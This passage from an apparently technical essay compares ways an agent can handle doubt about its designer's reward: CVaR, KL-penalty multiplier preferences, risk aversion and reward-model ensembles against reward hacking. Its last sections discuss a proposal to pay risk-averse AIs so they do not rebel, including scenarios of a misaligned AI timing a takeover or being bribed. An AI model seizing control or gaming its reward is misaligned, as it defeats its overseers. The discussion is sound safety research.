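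RAIL applies CVaR to runs under a single learned reward, so it guards against bad luck but not against having learned the wrong reward. Bayesian REX maximises the mean reward over the same posterior that BROIL used. That mean rewarded standing in the white area about as much as picking up trash, because the two occurred together in the demonstrations. Many individual hypotheses gave the white area a negative weight, so a policy couldn't do well under them by only standing there.

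In a simplified Atari boxing game, policy-gradient BROIL scored 23.9 on average, while the five alternatives scored between −15.0 and 1.7. In another task, a simulated arm had to reach a target near an unfamiliar region. BROIL's arm spent 1.7 steps in that region, compared with 13.5 for Bayesian REX's. Both spent about the same amount of time on the target.

These tests are better evidence than the grid because they used the true task rather than the posterior. They suggest that a posterior built from a handful of comparisons can be badly wrong in ways that caution helps with. They don't refute the theorem that neutrality is best on average, because each test covers one designer's intent and one such posterior. For TrashBot and boxing, Javed and colleagues also reported results for the best $\lambda$ they tried, which favours their method.

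### Later work on language models

*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) later applied CVaR to other unknown parameters. It estimates the gradient in much the same way, by averaging over the sampled parameter values that lead to the highest costs.

For language models, most of the work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and then train the language model to score well on it. A common way to represent doubt about the reward is to train several reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three existing ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The third is close to the smooth model. When the hypotheses don't disagree much, a Taylor expansion of $\varphi$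 around the mean value $\bar V$ gives

$$\text{certainty equivalent}\approx \bar V-\tfrac12\Big(-\frac{\varphi''(\bar V)}{\varphi'(\bar V)}\Big)\mathrm{Var}(V_w)$$

For the robot facing a total of 59 or 51, the mean is 55, the variance is 16 and the square root's aversion at 55 is 1/110, so the formula gives 54.93, which matches the exact figure. The one real difference is that RLHF methods usually apply the penalty to each answer, whereas $\varphi$ applies to the whole policy. If a policy hedges by mixing answers that are each good under a different hypothesis, its $V_w$ varies little across hypotheses, but a per-answer penalty still applies in full to every answer.

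*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* proposes replacing the ensemble with a single model that predicts a distribution of rewards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) keeps the ensemble, or asks a language model about its uncertainty, and uses the resulting estimate in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates the reward model's uncertainty, uses it to reweight the training signal, and reports less reward hacking on three datasets. Such reweighting looks closer to shrinkage than to aversion, since its purpose is to limit the influence of unreliable scores.

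*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses CVaR, but over the worst fraction of a model's responses under a single reward model. This is risk aversion about outcomes rather than ambiguity aversion about the true reward, so it offers no protection if the reward model is wrong.

### Who should set the parameter?

Brown and colleagues leave the choice to the user, according to the stakes. A car that sees an unknown object in the road should be very cautious, while a vacuum robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern needn't be. This advice is sensible, but a neutral agent could also behave this way if the reward hypotheses for cars included much larger penalties, so the builder should represent the stakes in $w$ where possible.

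The posterior can't contain an allowance for its own errors, but the reweighting view of CVaR suggests how to choose $q$ to provide one. If no hypothesis is really more than $1/q$ times as probable as the agent believes, the CVaR is a lower bound on the true expected return. A builder could test the agent on past tasks where people eventually established what the designer wanted. If hypotheses that the agent had rated at 10% turned out to be true 20% of the time, and no others were underestimated by a larger factor, then $q$ should be about 1/2. The builder is better placed to run this test than any single designer, who sees too few cases. The agent shouldn't set $q$ from its own posterior, because $q$ is meant to allow for errors in that posterior.

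CVaR gives no protection against an intention that nobody thought to include, because a hypothesis with probability 0 stays at 0 however small $q$ is. Rare hypotheses are nearly as hard to guard against, because it takes a long record to tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 1%.

Tuning $\lambda$ on trial tasks may not produce a value that suits other tasks, since the best values reported by Javed and colleagues were 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for boxing. Very low values can also hurt training. In a navigation task, training with $\lambda=0$ produced a policy with worse average return and worse CVaR than training with $\lambda=0.2$, probably because the agent was learning from too few hypotheses at a time.

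The right degree of aversion may also change as the agent learns. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) studies agents that are unsure how the world responds to their actions, and argues for judging options by a low quantile of the posterior at first and a higher one later. Caution prevents disasters early on, when the agent knows almost nothing. Later, the actions it is still unsure about are the ones it has rarely tried, and constant caution would stop it from ever learning about them. The argument carries over to rewards only if the agent can learn something about what its designer wants by trying an action. The office robot learns nothing about that from filing papers unless the designer comes back and reacts.

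## The case for a worst case with a price: KL penalties and multiplier preferences

Under CVaR, a pessimist can raise a hypothesis's probability to at most $1/q$ times the agent's own figure, with no penalty for changes within that limit. A softer rule permits any change to the probabilities but penalizes large departures from the posterior more than small ones. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced such a rule, called *multiplier preferences*, in 2001 to model people who have a best guess about how the economy works but don't fully trust it.

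### The adversary's tilted beliefs

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes the rule as a game. The agent picks a policy, and an imagined adversary then replaces the posterior $p(w)$ with another distribution $\tilde p(w)$ to make the expected return as low as possible. The adversary pays $\theta$ times the KL divergence between the two distributions, and the agent counts this payment in the policy's favour:

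$$\min_{\tilde p}\Big\{\sum_w \tilde p(w)V_w(\pi)+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,p)\Big\},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,p)=\sum_w\tilde p(w)\ln\frac{\tilde p(w)}{p(w)}$$

A high $\theta$ means that the agent trusts its posterior, because the adversary can then afford only small changes.

To find the adversary's best choice, define

$$Z=\sum_w p(w)\,e^{-V_w(\pi)/\theta},\qquad p^*(w)=\frac{p(w)\,e^{-V_w(\pi)/\theta}}{Z}$$

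Taking logarithms of the second equation gives $V_w=-\theta\ln Z-\theta\ln\big(p^*(w)/p(w)\big)$. Substituting this for $V_w$ turns the expression in braces into

$$-\theta\ln Z+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The adversary controls only the last term, which is never negative and equals zero when $\tilde p=p^*$. So it chooses $p^*$, the posterior tilted toward hypotheses under which the policy does badly, and the agent's value is

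$$-\theta\ln\sum_w p(w)\,e^{-V_w(\pi)/\theta}$$

Bet on intent is worth 10 under $w_1$ and 0 under $w_2$. With $\theta=5$, the adversary multiplies the weight on $w_1$ by $e^{-2}\approx0.135$ and leaves the weight on $w_2$ alone, so after rescaling, the probability of $w_1$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.12. The expected reward under these tilted beliefs is 1.19. The KL divergence is 0.328, so the penalty adds $5\times0.328=1.64$ and brings the value to 2.83. Steady and Coin keep their values of 4 and 5 because each has the same expected return under both hypotheses, so tilting the beliefs would add a penalty without lowering the expected reward. The robot therefore ranks the options in the same order as the other agents that are cautious only about the true reward. It prefers Bet on intent to Steady only if $\theta$ is above about 12.

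The adversary could also move all the probability onto a single hypothesis $w$, for a penalty of $\theta\ln(1/p(w))$. The agent's value therefore never exceeds $V_w(\pi)+\theta\ln(1/p(w))$ for any $w$. The rule takes probabilities into account through this penalty, which is larger for rarer hypotheses. At $p(w_1)=0.99$ and $\theta=5$, the robot values Bet on intent at 9.7, close to the neutral value of 9.9.

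But the logarithm grows slowly, so high stakes can outweigh it. The neutral agent valued shredding the oldest papers at −10.1, but with $\theta=5$ the multiplier agent values it at about −1,977. It would accept a certain loss of 1,900 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 2,000, so here it behaves almost like the worst-case agent. The rule is graded only when the hypotheses disagree by an amount comparable to $\theta$.

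### An exponential φ in disguise

The closed form is also a case of the smooth ambiguity model. If $\varphi(x)=-e^{-x/\theta}$, its inverse is $\varphi^{-1}(y)=-\theta\ln(-y)$, and the certainty equivalent is

$$\varphi^{-1}\Big(\sum_w p(w)\,\varphi(V_w)\Big)=-\theta\ln\sum_w p(w)\,e^{-V_w/\theta}$$

For Bet on intent, the average of $\varphi$ is −0.568, and applying the inverse of $\varphi$ gives 2.83 again. An agent that fears an adversary makes the same choices as one that applies an exponential curve to each hypothesis's return.

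Strzalecki proved that this overlap is unique. In a wider family called variational preferences, the adversary can choose any distribution, subject to a penalty that can be any suitable function of that distribution. Bariletto and colleagues note that this family includes Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, for which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. Among variational preferences, only those with a penalty of $\theta$ times the KL divergence can also be written as an average of $\varphi$. Conversely, the exponential is the only curved $\varphi$ that gives variational preferences, so the square-root agent's preferences can't be represented by an adversary of this kind.

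The reason is that adding the same constant to every return never changes a variational agent's choices. For an agent that averages $\varphi$, this requires $\varphi(x+k)$ to be a rescaled and shifted copy of $\varphi(x)$ for every $k$, and only straight lines and exponentials have that property. The multiplier robot, unlike the square-root robot, therefore makes the same choice whether or not it has already earned 50 points elsewhere. Its choices still depend on the unit of reward, so if a builder multiplies all rewards by 3, $\theta$ must rise from 5 to 15 to keep them the same.

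### Without gambles of known odds

Suppose the scanner is gone, and every option depends only on what the designer wants. An expected-utility agent with utility $-e^{-x/5}$ over outcomes would also value Bet on intent at 2.83. It would agree with the multiplier robot about every other option too, since both average the same exponential with the same probabilities. Strzalecki notes that, in general, when all the uncertainty is of the kind with no given odds, nobody can tell a multiplier agent from a more risk-averse expected-utility agent.

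The two robots differ on Coin, which the multiplier robot values at 5 and the risk-averse robot values at 2.83. Strzalecki uses the same comparison to measure $\theta$ in people. The sure amount someone would accept in place of a bet on the urn with known contents shows the curvature of $u$. The corresponding amount for the urn with unknown contents then shows $\theta$, provided the person is indifferent between the two colours and so gives each a probability of 1/2.

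The kind of caution depends on what the adversary may change. If it could also change the odds that the scanner jams, the robot would value Coin at 2.83 and choose as a risk-averse agent would. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to Ambiguity and Model Misspecification in Dynamic Stochastic Environments*, pose two optimization problems that use this sort of penalty, one of which guards against errors in the overall forecast of what the agent will observe. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* likewise separates doubt about the prior over models from doubt about each model. For the office robot, the first would be doubt that $w_1$ and $w_2$ are equally likely, and the second would be doubt that the scanner jams half the time.

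The formula therefore doesn't by itself make a system cautious about its designer's intent. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses it to train language models, with an adversary that reweights the mix of safe and unsafe examples in the training data. As the paper says, this is not caution about errors in the preference model. For that, the adversary would have to reweight something else.

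### One formula for reward-model ensembles

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, published in June 2026, puts the adversary where this subject needs it, on the reward itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that reward comes from a learned reward model. The paper treats the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as uncertain and lets an adversary tilt its distribution at a price. An ensemble of $K$ equally trusted reward models with scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ then gives the effective reward

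$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\theta\ln\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K e^{-r_i(x,y)/\theta}\Big)$$

The usual ways of combining an ensemble's scores all follow from this. As $\theta$ grows, the penalty keeps the adversary closer to the original weights, so $\tilde r$ approaches the mean score. The adversary shifts all the weight to the lowest score as $\theta$ shrinks to zero, and $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. If the score is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\tilde r$ is exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\theta)$, the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

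For other distributions, the variance rule is only an approximation. Two reward models that score a response 10 and 0 give the same numbers as Bet on intent, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 25:

| $\theta$ | Adversary's probability for the higher score | Exact value | Variance approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 2.83 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 1.37 | −1.25 |
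| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.69 | −7.5 |

At $\theta=1$, the approximation gives −7.5, although no weighted average of the two models' scores can be negative. The penalty grows with the square of the disagreement, while the most the agent can lose grows only in proportion to it. So the variance rule can be more pessimistic than the minimum, even though developers usually adopt it as a milder alternative.

The paper nevertheless recommends the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is also unreliable with few models. The exact formula overstates the value on average, and at low $\theta$ a single low score can dominate the result. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models. The paper's argument is reasonable when $\theta$ is large compared with the disagreement between models, but otherwise the impossible values in the table seem a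 worse problem than the exact formula's bias.

A second derivation in the same paper gives the formula with the opposite signs, $+\theta\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\theta}]$. It uses *control as inference*, which treats choosing well as a problem of statistical inference. Rewards are shifted so that the highest possible reward is 0, and a response with reward $r$ is assumed to be "optimal" with probability $e^{r/\theta}$. Averaging this probability over the uncertain reward and converting the result back into a reward gives the formula with plus signs. Under this formula, uncertainty makes a response more attractive. At $\theta=5$, Bet on intent is worth 7.17, which is as far above 5 as the pessimistic value is below it.

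The optimism comes from averaging $e^{r/\theta}$, not from Bayesian reasoning itself. When $\theta=5$, a reward of 10 counts about seven times as much as a reward of 0 in that average. An ordinary Bayesian who wants a high reward averages the reward itself and gets 5. Someone who wants to avoid reward hacking has no obvious reason to accept the exponential weighting.

### One adversary or one for each response

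In the derivation for RLHF, the adversary chooses a distribution over reward hypotheses separately for each response. An adversary that must choose one distribution for the whole policy is weaker, and the policy can hedge against it. Tossing a coin to decide how to file the papers keeps its full value of 5 against this weaker adversary, as it does under the worst-case rule. If the adversary can choose after seeing how the coin lands, the policy's value is only 2.83, less than that of dusting the desk.

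The minimum of an average is at least as large as the average of separate minimums, so for the same average return and the same $\theta$, an adversary that acts on each response is at least as strong as a single adversary. The designer has only one set of wishes, which is a reason to use the single adversary. But a reward model's errors can differ between prompts. It might overrate long answers to one question and short answers to another, and an adversary that can only choose which model to believe couldn't represent that. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) let the true reward depart from the learned one separately for each prompt. They prove that if the policy can also choose its behaviour freely for each prompt, the problem splits into one game per prompt. A real language model has less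 freedom, because the same parameters produce all its answers.

The length of the job also matters if the agent adds up returns instead of averaging them. Filing 100 desks by date for the same designer brings 1,000 points or 0. With $\theta=5$ and a single adversary that incurs the KL penalty once, the whole job is worth only about 3.5 points, or 0.035 per desk. To value each desk at 2.83 again, the builder would have to raise $\theta$ to 500. RLHF mostly avoids this problem because its objective is an average over prompts.

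### What ensembles do in practice

The mean and the minimum are the two extremes of $\theta$, so experiments that compare them are evidence about how much caution is useful. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first such comparison for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment to label the training data. They then trained five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters, on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, to roughly match how often human annotators disagree.

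With best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final true score above that of a single reward model by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the true score eventually fell under selection by the mean, but not under selection by the minimum or the variance-penalised score. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty on the language model, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance substantially.

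Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch and made five reward models from each, so they could compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members didn't. On summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model preferred the selected answer to the original model's answer this often:

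| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90% |

The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. Part of the problem with a minimum is that each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding a constant to a model's scores for two answers to the same prompt doesn't change how they compare, so the lowest score could come from whichever model happened to have the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

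Some errors remained with every ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the helpful-assistant data were lists, but the share rose to roughly 50% after reinforcement learning against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and became short and vague when rewarded for factual accuracy. All the reward models in the ensemble gave these features high scores, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

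Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that no way of combining the scores can correct an error that all the models share. Suppose every model overrates confident answers by the same amount. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were that much better, so neither the scores nor the disagreement between them can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them takes outside evidence, such as a correct answer to check against. Like CVaR, the multiplier formula can't protect against a reward hypothesis that the ensemble assigns zero probability.

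They also work out how much extra models are worth. If $J$ models have errors with equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones. In one of their tests with real reward models, four were worth only about 1.5.

In another test, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, compared with 13 each for the minimum and the variance-penalised score, and 9 for the best single judge. The differences between the mean and the other rules were not statistically significant. Compared with the average single judge, using all five raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points and clearly reduced how much the scores overstated quality.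 The small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test was a weak comparison of the rules.

Wang and colleagues found that pessimism reduced performance more. Standard reinforcement learning with PPO, a common training algorithm, reached a peak true score of 1.20, as judged by a separate reward model. Worst-case training reached 0.79. Their own method, which minimises worst-case regret instead, reached 1.43.

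These results support using several reward models, preferably with different pretraining. It is much less clear whether to be more pessimistic than the models' mean reward. The best evidence for pessimism is the experiment by Coste and colleagues with noisy labels, where the models made different mistakes and their disagreement was informative.

### What could justify a particular θ?

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* sets $\theta$ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. This removes a parameter, but the paper describes the choice as a simplification and says that the two penalties have different roles. The KL penalty limits the language model, while the $\theta$ penalty limits the imagined adversary. Using one coefficient for both also gives an odd weight on the variance. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and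 colleagues used, the weight would be $1/(2\times0.01)=50$, whereas they reported good results with weights of 0.1 and 0.5.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that models trained on fixed data to stay closer to the original model hacked their reward more when they continued learning online. That caution applies to the policy, so the result isn't evidence against pessimism over reward hypotheses.

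Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, suggest a more principled way to choose $\theta$, using detection error probabilities. These measure the chance that a statistical test on the available data would confuse the agent's own model with the adversary's. If the data could easily rule out the adversary's beliefs, the agent has no reason to fear them and $\theta$ is too low. With $\theta=5$, the adversary lowers the probability of date order from 0.5 to 0.12. A builder with records of ten comparable designers could tell these two rates apart with an error of about 8%, and with a hundred records would almost never be wrong. More data would therefore justify a higher $\theta$, so a builder can make the robot's caution depend on the quality of its evidence.

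A builder could also start from how wrong the posterior might be. Because the agent's value is a minimum over all distributions, the expected return under the correct distribution $p_{\text{true}}$ satisfies

$$\sum_w p_{\text{true}}(w)V_w(\pi)\ \ge\ \text{value}-\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{true}}\,\|\,p)$$

Suppose past tasks show that when the robot assigns a probability of 50%, the correct probability lies between 40% and 60%. The KL divergence is then at most 0.02. For Bet on intent, the $\theta$ that gives the best guarantee is about 25, and the guarantee is $4.5-0.5=4$, the same as under the maxmin rule with that range.

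For shredding, the same limit of 0.02 gives a best $\theta$ of about 1,500. The adversary then raises the probability of the contract from 1% to 3.6%, which seems a sensible allowance for error, whereas $\theta=5$ raised it to almost 100%. No single $\theta$ suits both decisions, so a fixed limit on the divergence is easier to justify than a fixed $\theta$. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses a fixed limit, although its adversary reweights stretches of training text instead of reward hypotheses. A developer sets the limit, and the algorithm recalculates $\theta$ at each training step.

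With a fixed limit on divergence, the rule becomes maxmin expected utility over all distributions within that limit of the posterior. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) relate several such games to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. A fixed limit also helps when an agent learns its rewards. Multiplying every reward by 3 multiplies every option's value by 3 and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the builder doesn't need to adjust anything when the unit changes. However, the agent loses the simple formula with one exponential $\varphi$, which is a large part of why economists usually use a fixed penalty weight instead.

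## The case for a single attitude: risk aversion about outcomes

The multiplier agent applies an exponential curve to the expected return under each hypothesis. A simpler agent would apply the same curve to the final result, whatever caused it, and have no separate attitude to uncertainty about the true reward. It would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, so it would never give up reward to avoid free information, as ambiguity-averse agents sometimes do. Over a long series of tasks, it would treat misreading the designer as worse than a scanner jam, but it would not do so on a single task, which is the obvious objection to it.

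### Constant absolute risk aversion

An agent has *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA) if its utility for a result $x$ is $u(x)=-e^{-\alpha x}$, where a higher $\alpha$ means more aversion. Its certainty equivalent for a gamble $X$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}(X)=-\frac1\alpha\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\alpha X}\big]$$

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an even chance of \$100 or nothing. With $\alpha=0.01$ per dollar, the average of $e^{-\alpha X}$ is 0.684 and the certainty equivalent is about \$38. The agent would take the gamble over a sure \$37 but not over a sure \$39.

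If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the average of $e^{-\alpha(X+Y)}$ is the product of the averages of $e^{-\alpha X}$ and $e^{-\alpha Y}$. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so $\mathrm{CE}(X+Y)=\mathrm{CE}(X)+\mathrm{CE}(Y)$. A CARA agent can therefore value each independent gamble without knowing about the others. This stops working when the gambles depend on the same unknown fact, such as what the designer wants.

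### A hundred desks

Suppose the office robot has 100 desks to deal with and applies CARA utility to its total score, with $\alpha=0.01$ per point. If it feeds all the papers through the scanner, 100 independent coin flips determine the total, which averages 500. Each desk has a variance of 25, so the total has a variance of 2,500 and a standard deviation of 50. One desk is worth $-100\ln\big((1+e^{-0.1})/2\big)\approx4.875$ points, so all 100 are worth about 487.5.

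If every desk belongs to the same designer and the robot files everything by date, all 100 results depend on whether a single hypothesis is true. The total is either 1,000 or 0. Its mean is still 500, but its standard deviation is now 500, and its certainty equivalent is $-100\ln\big((1+e^{-10})/2\big)\approx69.3$.

The robot would give up 12.5 points on average to avoid the independent coin flips, but about 431 to avoid the shared uncertainty. Dusting every desk earns a certain 400 points, so the robot ranks scanning first, dusting second and filing by date last. Ordinary risk aversion thus gives this robot the same ranking that agents cautious only about the true reward had for one desk.

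The amount at stake on each hypothesis makes the difference. If the 100 desks belong to several designers with independent wishes, filing by date becomes steadily more attractive:

| Desks per designer | Standard deviation of the total | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 487.5 |
| 10 | 158 | 379.9 |
| 25 | 250 | 245.7 |
| 100 | 500 | 69.3 |

The argument doesn't depend on a careful choice of $\alpha$. For 100 desks and one designer, the robot prefers scanning to dusting, and dusting to filing by date, for any $\alpha$ between about 0.0008 and 0.08. The top of this range is 100 times the bottom because filing 100 desks on one hypothesis is a single gamble with 100 times the stakes.

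The robot also requires more evidence when the stakes are higher. With $\alpha=0.01$, it would file one desk by date instead of dusting it if $p(w_1)$ were above about 0.41. To file all 100 desks that way, it would need $p(w_1)$ to be about 0.98, assuming the designer gives no feedback along the way.

It will also hedge. Filing 50 desks by date and 50 by subject gives a guaranteed 500 points, which is better than any other option. If it has already filed 99 desks by date, filing the last one by subject adds almost 10 to the certainty equivalent, while filing it by date adds less than 0.001. The difference is this large because a point on the last desk is worth far more if the other 99 turned out badly.

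### Whose total?

All of this requires applying the utility curve to the total. If a builder instead applies it to each desk separately and adds up the results, each desk is worth 4.875 whether a coin or the designer's wishes decide it. Both plans then come to 487.5, and the agent no longer treats a shared mistake as worse than independent bad luck. The same is true of reinforcement learning from human feedback if developers apply the curve to each answer's reward.

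Someone must also decide which results the total includes. If 1,000 copies of the robot each tidy one desk for the same designer, each copy faces one small gamble, but one misunderstanding would spoil all 1,000 desks. To be suitably cautious, each copy must count the others' results as well as its own. A CARA agent can ignore other results that are independent of its choice, but not results that depend on the same reward hypothesis.

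### Where one curve falls short

For a single action, the agent still values Coin and Bet on intent equally, so no value of $\alpha$ ranks Steady between them. A defender of the single attitude can reply that the designer has an even chance of 10 or 0 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to value them differently. That reply is convincing if both sets of odds are equally trustworthy.

But the posterior probabilities are often inaccurate, and risk aversion allows for the spread of possible results, not for errors in them. With $p(w_1)=0.99$, filing all 100 desks by date is worth about 460, so the robot prefers it to dusting. If the correct probability is 0.95, the same plan is worth only about 299, and the robot should have dusted. CVaR and the KL penalty can allow for this kind of error. Some algorithms use one risk measure for both uncertainties, but the builder then has to choose a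 single degree of caution for probabilities that are not equally trustworthy.

The calculation also needs a common reward scale. If we again add 6 points per desk to every return under $w_2$, the certainty equivalents for 100 desks become about 469 for dusting, 557 for scanning and 668 for filing by date, so filing by date moves from last place to first. Amounts of money don't have this problem, because a dollar is the same unit whatever the designer wants.

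The curve $u$ should represent only dislike of risk itself. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who takes a small sure sum over a small chance of a large one may dislike risk, or may simply have no use for so much money. An agent's reward hypotheses are supposed to measure how good each result is for the designer, so if the hundredth tidy desk matters less than the first, $w$ should already reflect that. An agent that takes its risk aversion from its designer must therefore avoid counting this diminishing value again in $u$.

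### The proposal in Risk-Averse AIs

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), written by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, is the fullest recent case for training AI systems to be risk averse. Thornley and MacAskill want insurance against a different problem from the office robot's. Training might fail and leave an AI with goals its developers never intended, such as making paperclips. Such an AI might try to seize control, because it would otherwise have little hope of achieving its goals. They propose paying it to cooperate, with money it can spend as it likes, subject to some vetting.

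Paying an AI to stay loyal would be far too expensive if the AI were risk neutral about resources. If it thought a rebellion had a 50% chance of winning the universe, it would want more than half the universe to stay loyal, even if it fully trusted the offer. Forethought therefore recommends training AIs toward CARA utility over their own wealth, including the present value of future payments. The utility function is $u(x)=1-e^{-\alpha x}$, and the running example uses $\alpha=0.01$ per dollar. (Adding the constant 1 doesn't affect choices.)

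Suppose a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, a successful one brings an enormous fortune, and the AI sees only a 51% chance that people will honour their offer of $x$ dollars. No fortune has a utility above 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. The AI cooperates if

$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x})>0.5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x>100\ln 51\approx393.2$$

An offer of \$394 is therefore enough. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day. A large enough offer exists only because the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion.

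A wide range of $\alpha$ would work. With $\alpha=0.000001$, the AI is almost neutral about bets of \$1,000, yet an offer of about \$3.94 million would still prevent the rebellion. If $\alpha$ is too high, however, the AI may choose a small theft over cooperating. The example AI prefers a 51% chance of \$394 for cooperating to a 99% chance of stealing \$10, but an AI with $\alpha=0.1$ would steal the \$10.

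Forethought chose CARA over other kinds of risk aversion partly because its utility has an upper limit and a CARA agent doesn't take more risk as it grows richer. CARA is also easy to reward accurately, since a trainer can tell which gamble the AI should pick without knowing what else it owns or expects to receive. The AI also has little reason to abandon CARA on reflection. With many kinds of risk aversion, an agent that refuses a favourable gamble once would accept it if it could repeat it often enough, which might lead the agent to act risk-neutrally every time. A CARA agent values a set of independent gambles at the sum of their separate values, so if it refuses a gamble once, it also refuses to take it a hundred times.

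### The AI's wealth and the designer's wishes

The proposal is to make the AI risk averse about its *own* resources. Forethought compares such an AI to a hedge fund trader, who is usually risk averse about personal wealth but whose bonuses encourage more risk-neutral decisions with the fund's money. Payments to the AI could likewise lead it to act with any attitude to risk that its user wants.

One of the training methods in *Risk-Averse AIs* makes the separation exact by setting the AI's pay so that the utility of its wealth rises linearly with its return. For example, with $\alpha=0.01$ and no starting wealth, an AI might receive \$51 for a return of 500 and \$161 for a return of 1,000. A certain return of 500 then gives it an expected utility of 0.4, as does an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. This AI is risk averse about dollars but risk neutral about return. If its return measured what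 the designer wanted, it would assign the same value, 500, to scanning 100 desks as to filing them all by date. It could therefore be very cautious about rebelling without being at all cautious about misreading its designer.

Forethought, however, gives a good reason to be wary of applying CARA to what the designer wants. In one example, an AI has CARA utility over the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. It gives up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI with CARA utility over human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of disaster, so Forethought advises companies not to combine CARA with unconstrained welfare maximisation.

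The office robot has the same problem with shredding the oldest papers, which has a 1% chance of losing 2,000. The neutral agent valued this at −10.1, but a CARA agent with $\alpha=0.01$ values it at about −1,540. Yet the same $\alpha$ lowers its valuation of 100 independent scans by only 12.5 points. A utility curve mild enough for everyday work can be extreme when large losses are possible, and with a single attitude the builder has no separate way to correct this.

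### Objections to the proposal

Most objections to *Risk-Averse AIs* concern insurance against misalignment, so they don't count directly against using risk aversion to handle doubt about a designer's intent. The most serious is that risk aversion might not generalise. Trainers can offer an AI small bets, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world, and critics doubt that a badly misaligned AI would carry its caution over from the bets to a takeover. Forethought accepts that generalisation could fail, and suggests training on prizes below \$1,000 and testing on prizes of up to \$100,000. It also notes that an AI might be risk averse at a roulette table, where the odds are clear, but not when considering rebellion, where they aren't. Its payment rule is meant to help with this, because trainers can use it without knowing what odds the AI assigns.

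Critics also argue that a cautious AI would wait until it was strong enough to be sure of winning, while a bolder one might try to take over too early, fail, and so give people a clear warning. Defenders reply that getting this warning requires letting AIs make attempts that might succeed, whereas a risk-averse AI would reveal its real goals more safely, through what it bought with its pay. The critics seem right that a failed takeover would convince more people than an odd purchase would, but it is a dangerous way to get evidence. The protection that risk aversion gives is also limited. An AI sure of receiving \$800 would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%, but a sufficiently powerful AI might think so.

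Another worry is that outsiders could bribe or threaten a risk-averse AI as easily as its developers could pay it. Bribes are the smaller problem, because a larger offer can't make up for the AI's doubt that it will be paid. If the AI sees a 51% chance that its developers will pay \$394 and at most a 50% chance that an outsider will pay at all, it stays loyal even if the outsider offers the whole universe. Threats are harder to dismiss, since this utility function gives large losses so much weight. Defenders expect developers' threats to be more credible than outsiders', because developers can watch the AI closely and stop its pay, but that depends on the AI believing it can't escape them.

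### Attitudes of current models

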